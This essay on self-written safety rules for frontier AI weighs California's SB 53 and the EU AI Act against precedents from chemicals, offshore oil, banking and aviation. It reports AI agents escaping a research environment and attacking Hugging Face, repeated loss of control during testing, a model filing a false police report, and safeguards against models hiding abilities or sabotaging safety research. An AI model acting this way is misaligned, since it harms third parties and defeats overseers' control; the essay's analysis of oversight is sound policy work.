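In Europe, the company would break even on releasing early if it had a 14 percent chance of paying the maximum fine, and would profit if the chance were lower. The size of the fine therefore matters less if the regulator rarely discovers violations.

Companies care about more than fines. A developer judged to have lied about its weapons safeguards could lose customers, employees and government contracts, and avoiding that might be worth far more than $1 million. But the prospect of these losses deters a violation only if the public would hear about it and understand it, and a missed deadline is easier to understand than a misread uplift study.

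### The Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, the Commission can start by requesting documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For this, it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

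The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer for violating the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. This is much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than SB 53, which goes straight to a small penalty.

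The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn probably matters more than the fine. In the example above, the company released a model early to gain $83 million. If it had to withdraw the model from the European market, it would lose some of the revenue that had made the breach worthwhile. A developer that kept to a lax framework could still face an order or a fine, because the Commission enforces the AI Act, not the framework.

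### Breaking a rule, weakening it and leaving it vague

Suppose a company's framework promises not to release any model above its weapons threshold unless the company's classifiers block at least 99 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. The classifiers for a new model above the threshold block only 95 percent. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own rule, and California can seek a penalty.

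Under SB 53, the company could instead change the promise to 90 percent and then release the model. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject it. Because the 30 days follow the change, the company could weaken the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons almost a month later. It would have to publish a transparency report with the model, which might alert a careful reader, but the public would have no chance to object beforehand.

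The company could also have promised from the start to apply only "robust safeguards as appropriate". A model could plausibly meet that promise whether its classifiers block 95 percent of the requests or 80 percent. The Attorney General could still argue that no reasonable person would call the safeguards robust, but he would have to prove it without a numerical standard.

In all three cases, the same model with the same weakness reaches the public. Only the first company has clearly violated SB 53, although it was the one that made a precise promise and left it in place. The penalties therefore give developers a reason to write vague rules or revise them early. Braithwaite also wanted companies to be able to change their rules quickly, but under his proposal an agency had to approve the change.

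### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training or delay a release if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it stopped promising to do so unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

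Anthropic gave several reasons. The science of testing was less conclusive than it had hoped in 2023, so there could be long periods when nobody could show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards, especially security against theft by a hostile state, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

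In return, Anthropic committed to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to issue risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Regular reports on the risk from all of a company's models could reveal more than a yes-or-no decision on whether one model has crossed a line.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but warned that without fixed tripwires, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He also read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

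A more basic objection is that a promise to pause has value mainly when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023. If a company can withdraw a commitment because its rivals have not made the same one, outsiders should not have relied on it much. Anthropic's argument about the least careful developers may well be right, but it supports a rule that binds every developer, and a company cannot write that rule alone.

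Anthropic openly announced that it was weakening its rule. SB 53 probably did not require even that announcement, because the duty to justify changes applies only to Anthropic's separate compliance framework. If the promise to pause had been in that framework, Anthropic could still have removed it lawfully, because the law requires a company to justify a change publicly but does not bind it to the earlier promise. The reasons Anthropic published would easily have met that requirement.

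### The watchdog's allegations

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53, less than six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

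OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

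The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

A company that writes a rule shouldn't benefit from writing it badly, whoever is right about the text. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not require them to treat a framework that way. The same problem could easily arise over weapons, since OpenAI could wait for a test result before explaining how many novices a model must help to "enable" them.

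Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its new Astra models. This kind of allegation is far easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has published a document, but not whether a model has long-range autonomy or whether a weapons test was good enough.

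As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public penalties under SB 53 and no public Commission fines under the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge its record. California's lack of public penalties is harder to excuse because SB 53 had been in force for eleven months.

### The Hugging Face incident

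In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from the company's research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

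The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The agents were out of OpenAI's control, but the attack did not fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The broader categories in an earlier version of the bill might have covered it. Senator Scott Wiener said Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047.

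The EU code would probably have been stricter, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them, even if no one has been killed or injured.

OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, described this as the first request by a major AI company for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

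OpenAI deserves some credit for the request, since companies seldom ask for a duty that would have applied to their own worst failure. But the proposed definition fits that failure closely and leaves out others. OpenAI would have no new duty to report that a model under evaluation gave a tester a workable plan for a chemical weapon, or that an employee used an unreleased model to design one, because neither event would breach a third party's security.

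### The state turns to older laws

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of attorneys general from other states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

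On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies, and continued testing despite having evidence that its containment was inadequate. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes the problem seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

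No court has ruled on these allegations. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own policies if they are part of its framework. But it limits penalties to $1 million per violation, while the older laws the state chose also let it ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a violation of another statute.

The older laws also use a public standard. A court decides whether something is a public nuisance by asking whether it substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and a company cannot answer that question by pointing to its own framework. If the suit succeeds, California will have regained through the courts some of what it gave up when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The same reasoning could in principle apply to a developer whose model kept giving people serious help with weapons.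 But setting a threshold this way would be slow and uncertain, and a court might not act until the danger was obvious.

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one developer, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue, so they too relied on unfair competition law. That law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is about public danger.

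### Who checks whether developers comply

All of these cases began with something outsiders could see, such as a published document, a missing one or an attack on another company. None was mainly about weapons assistance, where a violation would usually be less visible. If a developer tested its model's biological abilities poorly or quietly loosened a classifier, outsiders might not find out until someone misused the model.

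ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argued before the law took effect that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely support this prediction. A watchdog group and journalists raised the alleged violations of SB 53, and the victim of the July attack alerted OpenAI.

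*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more hopeful. In its view, SB 53 gives government bodies the means to verify what companies claim. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, so it need not solve everything at once. Much depends on how California implements it, including how much detail frameworks must include and how officials sort through incident reports.

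The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Carnegie report also says California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents, so it treats verification as something the state still has to build. ARI is right about what SB 53 requires today, and the Carnegie report is persuasive about what the state could add without writing the thresholds itself.

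To check the promise to block 99 percent of dangerous requests, a verifier would need the unredacted framework, the set of requests and access to the same version of the model that the public uses. It could then run the requests, count how many the model answers, and repeat the test after each major update. It would also need to check that the company had not trained the classifiers on those requests, perhaps by writing new ones of similar difficulty. The verifier would not have to decide whether 99 percent is the right number. But if the framework promises only "robust safeguards", the verifier has nothing to count, so frameworks have to be detailed before anyone can verify compliance with them.

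A verifier also needs access to the information. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state's allegations are accurate, even an investigation with legal powers could not quickly establish how many incidents had occurred, and a routine inspector without those powers would do worse.

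Another difficulty is that an investigator that needs the company's permission, models and money cannot easily continue after the company wants it to stop. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI paid for. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased, and OpenAI had good reason to pay for an examination of its own failure. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

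The enforcers have ties to the industry too. Sludge's *AI companies are funding the AGs investigating them* (2026) found that Google, Meta and Amazon each donated equal sums to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gave the Republican association $250,000 in May. That month, the Democratic association received $25,000 from xAI, which Bonta was investigating over sexually explicit deepfakes made with its Grok model. Bonta, a Democrat, still sued OpenAI, so the donations are weak evidence of influence.

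The movement of experts between governments and companies is probably a bigger concern. Since finishing their work on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group has since moved to OpenAI. Few people understand these models well enough to check a developer's claims about weapons risk, and the companies can usually pay them more than the state.

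## Evidence from other industries where firms write their own safety rules

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so other industries offer better evidence about what happens when firms write their own safety rules. Chemical companies, oil producers, banks and aircraft makers have written their own rules or checked their own work on a regulator's behalf, under very different degrees of public control.

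### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, a company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members that fell short, but had never done so.

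In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

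Members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, although this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that it would probably have made anyway.

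King and Lenox also found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. They suggested that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look careful. However, members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully. Emissions are also a poor measure of other parts of the codes, such as preparing for accidents.

The voluntary AI frameworks were designed much like Responsible Care, since each developer set its own targets and judged its own progress. A published framework can also hide poor safety practices, because most readers can't tell a weak framework from a strong one. But the chemical association had about 180 members, and an obscure member could rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation. The leading AI developers are few and well known, so each would bear more of the blame for its own failure.

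The nuclear power industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better. Its safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge a company's performance. The chemical association has since made outside verification a condition of membership, according to Coglianese and Nash.

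### State laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures, but the laws did not dictate how much pollution to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared factories subject to these laws with others, using data on about 31,000 factories across the country. Those subject to the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution.

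This is the best evidence that a legal duty to plan can change what firms do, even when the law sets no target. The result is encouraging for SB 53, which also makes a plan compulsory.

But the factories supplied the measurements themselves. Under the federal reporting rules, a factory had to report its releases of a listed chemical only if it used more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year. A factory just above that threshold could use slightly less, and all its releases of that chemical would disappear from the database even though almost nothing had changed. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) summarised an analysis of Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law, where up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in releases may have come from factories dropping below a reporting threshold. Rankings that sorted factories into quarters by their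 reported releases could be wrong 45 percent of the time.

The frontier AI laws have a similar cutoff at 10^26 computing operations, and they also don't require reports on a model just below it. Changes in what companies report can also be a misleading guide to whether a law works. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution programmes, explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Similarly, if AI developers report more safety incidents next year, California will not know whether their models have become more dangerous or the developers are reporting incidents more honestly.

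The biggest difference from SB 53 is that the planning laws dealt with routine pollution. Factories release chemicals every day, so Bennear could compare thousands of plants before and after a law. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for a similar comparison of states with and without SB 53. Cutting waste can also save a factory money on materials, whereas refusing more requests may only annoy a developer's customers.

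### Offshore platforms that need an accepted safety case

Britain gave its offshore regulator much more power after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988. Workers had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance, and gas escaped and exploded. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator be required to show that its platform was safe, because detailed rules written for every platform would not suit any of them well.

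Under regulations adopted in 1992, the operator writes a document called a safety case. It must identify everything that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator must send the case for a new platform to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, at least six months before production starts. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the case. The regulator must also accept any material change to the case, and an operator that departs from the procedures in the case commits an offence.

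The operator calculates the risks of its own design but does not decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose it plans to put sleeping quarters beside a gas compressor and calculates that each worker there would have a 1 in 500 chance of dying in an accident each year. The regulator's general guidance treats anything above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, so the operator would have to change the design whatever the cost. If a new design lowered the risk to 1 in 5,000, the operator would still have to add a blast wall unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the extra safety.

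Britain's offshore safety regime comes closer to Braithwaite's full model than any of the AI laws, but showing that it works is harder. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters were also rare before then, and the inquiry led to many other changes at the same time. Gas leaks are more informative because they are far more common than explosions. Operators have to report them, so the regulator can see whether safety is getting worse before anyone dies.

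AI regulation could copy other industries by letting the regulator reject a firm's plan, requiring a new decision after every material change and setting a public limit on risk. The EU's AI Office may have about a week to read a new framework before a model's release, compared with six months for a new platform.

AI developers would find the calculations much harder to copy. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves and pipes fail, but developers have no comparable records of how often people succeed in making a weapon with a chatbot's help. An accident can also kill an oil company's own staff and destroy an expensive platform. The victims of a weapons attack would mostly be strangers to the developer, so it has less reason to be careful unless the law gives it more.

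### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banking is the closest match to a developer that tests its own model against a threshold, because a bank also measures its own risk and faces stricter requirements if the result is bad. Regulators make a bank fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, let banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A bank needed less capital when its estimates were lower.

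Supervisors had to approve these models. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. As written, these rules were far stricter than SB 53.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the banks' estimates of default risk with what happened to German loans between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had adopted the new approach, including the largest. These banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. So for a while, each bank estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate affected its capital requirement and for loans where it did not.

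| | Average estimated chance of default | Share of loans that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the bank's capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not affect the bank's capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank where it affected capital.

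The banks' estimates were furthest off for the loans they rated safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default rates, they predicted about 6 defaults per 10,000 loans, and 53 occurred. Under the official formula, a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital on these loans. A bank held about €1.90 of capital for every €100 of such lending without collateral, but the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all the loans under the new approach, the shortfall was about €34.7 billion, or 76 percent of what the banks were required to hold against the part without collateral.

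The banks probably knew that they were understating risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they consider a more innocent explanation. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower will offer the best terms and win the loan, so banks will tend to make the loans they have misjudged. The researchers could not rule this out, but the banks had too little capital under either explanation.

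Supervisors approved all of these models but missed the problem. They had hundreds to examine, looked at them one at a time and did not see the loans' interest rates. A sudden fall in the banks' estimates for existing loans would have attracted attention, but there was none when those loans moved to the new approach. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would have adapted to those too.

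Supervisors eventually became stricter. The European Central Bank (ECB) began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 inspections at banks and produced more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct (ECB, 2021). The corrections raised the official measure of risk for the investigated models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. According to the ECB, when a model seemed too optimistic, supervisors often multiplied its estimates or set a minimum for them. Such a minimum limits how much a firm can gain from optimistic estimates.

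An AI developer has at least as much discretion as these banks. It chooses how hard its staff try to draw out a model's abilities, which novices to recruit and which baseline to use. The final result can be too low even if each choice is honest. So far, however, developers have mostly erred toward caution, applying safeguards before they were sure that a model needed them. The German evidence suggests that this caution is most likely to lapse when it is most expensive. A regulator should therefore be most suspicious when a company short of money finds that its best model falls just below a threshold that would require expensive safeguards.

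Behn and colleagues could expose the banks because they had records of almost 300,000 loans, thousands of which defaulted. Suppose a developer says that its model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Thirty years without an attack would be 99.7 percent likely at the developer's figure and 97 percent likely at the true one, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which figure was right.

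The comparison between two banks would be easier to reproduce for AI. A regulator could give the same AI model to the developer's staff and to a testing group that has nothing to gain from either result. If the developer's estimates of uplift were consistently lower than the testing group's, the regulator would have evidence of bias without waiting for an attack.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. On 8 March 2017 it certified the first Boeing 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate, because the plane was the twelfth variant of a design from the 1960s. The MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian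 Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff blamed the crashes on failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight, rather than on any one mistake (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*; reported in Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

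The most important finding for AI is that the FAA's own managers undercut the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The investigators called this regulatory capture. The FAA could legally refuse to certify the plane and employed people who could see some of the problems, but neither helped when its managers deferred to the company. A veto and a few good biologists would not be enough for an AI regulator if its leaders were unwilling to delay an important American company's product.

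AI developers release updated models every few months and may be tempted to treat each one as a small change to a model that has already passed, much as a new plane can be certified as a variant of an old one. Several small changes can together have a large effect, as they did for the 737.

Still, the FAA had far more control over Boeing than any American state has over an AI developer. It could also learn from its failure quickly, because investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the software's role within months. Regulators could then ground every plane of that type. After a weapons attack, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot, let alone which answer had helped. A developer could withdraw a model as quickly as regulators grounded the 737 MAX if the model is available only through the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall a model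 that people have already downloaded.

### The conditions for success

These cases suggest several conditions under which firms can safely write their own rules. No case isolates a single condition, so the table is a judgment about what probably mattered.

| Condition | Where it mattered | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The public sets a limit on risk | British platforms had one | Not in the American states, and only partly in the EU |
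| A regulator can stop the activity | British platforms, American nuclear plants | In the EU, but California has to rely on older laws |
| Someone without a stake checks the firm's measurements | German banks did much of the measuring themselves | Occasionally, and mostly with the developer's permission |
| The regulator's leaders support its experts | The FAA's managers did not | Too early to tell |
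| Small failures are common and visible | Gas leaks, loan defaults | Hardly at all for attacks, but possible for refusals |
| The firm suffers if it is careless | Oil companies lose staff and platforms | Only through its reputation and the courts |

Stavins and Miller describe a model of when planning laws are likely to be the cheapest way to reduce a risk. It adds two conditions to those of Coglianese and Lazer, and frontier AI clearly meets both: a regulator would need a lot of information to write rules itself, and the size of the risk is uncertain. These conditions explain why a government might prefer planning rules to the alternatives, but they do not guarantee that the rules will work. When a risk is hard to measure, there is good reason to let the firm measure it, but a biased measurement is also hard to detect. German supervisors had this problem with loans, even though loans default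 every day and so provide data for checking the measurements.

With only a few developers, a regulator can review their frameworks more easily, but it cannot learn much from the kind of comparison Bennear made among 31,000 factories. If even one company stopped cooperating, the regulator would have a large gap in its knowledge.

Managers' attitudes also matter. Coglianese and Nash describe research by Robert Kagan and others on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which found managers ranging from "true believers", who went beyond what the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. Planning rules require little extra from a true believer, and a laggard can easily satisfy them on paper. If the most careful AI developers have the best frameworks, that is weak evidence that the same law would restrain a careless one.

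Regulators can partly make up for the lack of accident statistics by counting smaller failures. A tester could send a model 3,000 varied requests that it should refuse. If the model refused all of them, the tester could be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate for requests of that kind was below 1 in 1,000. The result would not show how much harm one failure could do, but the regulator would not have to rely on the developer's estimate of the risk.

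## Whether the model gives developers' lines public legitimacy

By counting refusals, a regulator can learn whether a developer follows its own rules on what the model must refuse, but not whether the developer had the right to set those rules. Political theorists call that right legitimacy, and a rule can be legitimate without being good. For example, a town council has the right to set a speed limit, and drivers have a reason to obey it even if they think it is too low. A resident has no right to impose a limit on her street, even a sensible one.

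Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. This belief can be mistaken, as when voters trust a rigged election commission. A legitimate institution gives people what Buchanan and Keohane call a "content-independent" reason to comply, meaning one that does not depend on whether they approve of the particular rule.

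A company needs no public authority to turn a customer away. When its chatbot refuses a graduate student's question about a toxin, the company is acting much like a bookshop that chooses not to stock a book. It needs a stronger justification for the risks it allows, because a lax capability threshold raises the risk of an attack that could kill people who never agreed to the company's terms. Legitimacy therefore matters more for the threshold than for any single refusal, although it also starts to matter for refusals if every leading model declines the same legitimate research.

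### Input, throughput and output

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input and output. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput. When a town builds a flood wall, input legitimacy depends on whether residents had a say, usually by electing the council. Output legitimacy depends on whether the wall keeps their homes dry. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the council did the work in between competently, published its figures, listened to objections and had to answer for its decisions.

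*Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for bad results, but that a good process will not persuade the public to accept bad results or minimal participation. Schmidt still considers throughput, the quality of the process, indispensable. A corrupt or biased process damages confidence in everything else.

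The AI laws mostly offer throughput legitimacy, in the form of published frameworks, incident reports and, in Europe, written justifications. Voters' input stops at the definition of the harm, and evidence from other industries on output is mixed. If Schmidt is right, better documentation will not make up for the limited input or the uncertain output.

### Rule-makers whom nobody elected

Private bodies made rules with public effects long before AI companies did. In *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, Black (2008) studied regulators outside the state, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, whose forestry standards have no basis in law. She asked why people accept such bodies, not whether they should. People may accept a regulator because it serves their interests, because they approve of its aims or methods, or because they cannot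 imagine things being otherwise.

Black finds that people appeal to four things when they argue about whether a regulator deserves acceptance: its respect for law and fair procedure, the justice of its aims, its competence or results, and its democratic credentials. AI developers can make their strongest case on competence and their weakest on democratic credentials.

Black describes how non-state regulators can also gain respect by linking themselves to organisations that people already trust. A developer that publishes a "frontier AI framework" under California law may gain some of the law's standing, even though no official has judged the developer's threshold. Such acceptance can be a poor guide to performance. Black notes that chemical companies regarded Responsible Care as legitimate, but King and Lenox found that its members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

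Buchanan and Keohane do ask when people should accept an unelected institution. They had bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind, and because nobody can hold a worldwide election, they proposed a standard short of full democracy:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
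- Its conduct broadly matches its own stated procedures and goals.
- Outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can contest the standards by which others hold it to account.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the middle three criteria as matters of degree, so an institution that satisfies more of them has a stronger claim to legitimacy. The standard fits a company less well than it fits the World Trade Organization, which exists for a public purpose, because a developer also has investors to satisfy. This difference is a reason to apply the standard more strictly to the company. A developer covered by SB 53 can point to the consent of an elected legislature and perhaps to the lack of a better alternative. It does worst on the last criterion, because outsiders have no formal way to contest its threshold.

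### The argument for legitimacy

A defender of enforced self-regulation does not have to claim that voters chose each threshold. The best argument is that the whole arrangement passes authority from voters to the developer's document:

1. An elected legislature chose the scheme and named the harm it should prevent.
2. Developers must publish how they set their thresholds and, under the EU code, justify them in writing.
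3. The state can punish a developer that departs from its own rules.
4. If voters dislike the results, they can elect legislators who will change the law.
5. The people who know the most about the models write the rules.
6. Rules made under these conditions have public authority, even if many people would have written them differently.

It follows that developers' lines are legitimate. The first five premises are all at least partly true, so the argument depends on whether they support the sixth when taken together.

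#### The legislature's choice

Authorising a process does not always authorise its result. If a legislature tells a central bank to keep inflation near 2 percent, the bank's interest rates have public authority, because the legislature set the target and public officials appoint the people who pursue it. A law that lets parents set their children's bedtimes gives those bedtimes no public authority. Under SB 53, one developer could tolerate a hundred times as much risk as another and both could comply, so the legislature can't have chosen both levels of risk, though it may have permitted them.

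Laws often let people choose within a range. A driver may choose any speed up to the limit, and that choice is generally seen as legitimate. The defender can say the same of developers' lines, but SB 53 contains no such limit, and even under the EU code, each signatory writes its own test of what is acceptable.

Californians are also only about one in nine Americans, and a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic states tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. Someone in Nairobi bears part of the risk from a threshold set by a developer in San Francisco, but has no vote in California or the European Union, the two places where the law could change it.

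#### Publication

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature says that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". But Buchanan and Keohane argue that information helps only if outsiders can obtain it at reasonable cost and understand it, it reaches the people entitled to judge, and those people have a reason to use it. Even then, they call accountability "narrow" unless outsiders can also challenge the standards.

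SB 53 gives the public two ways to raise concerns. A developer's transparency report must include a way for people to contact the company, and the Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the company does not have to answer, and the office must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Neither channel entitles people to a reply if they complain that a threshold is too lax, so the law provides little beyond disclosure on thresholds.

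Outsiders have still made some use of what developers publish. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public. Buchanan and Keohane argue that scattered watchdogs can deter misconduct, since insiders never know when someone will combine the separate pieces of information. Such scrutiny protects the public much better when a developer breaks its commitments than when the commitments themselves are weak.

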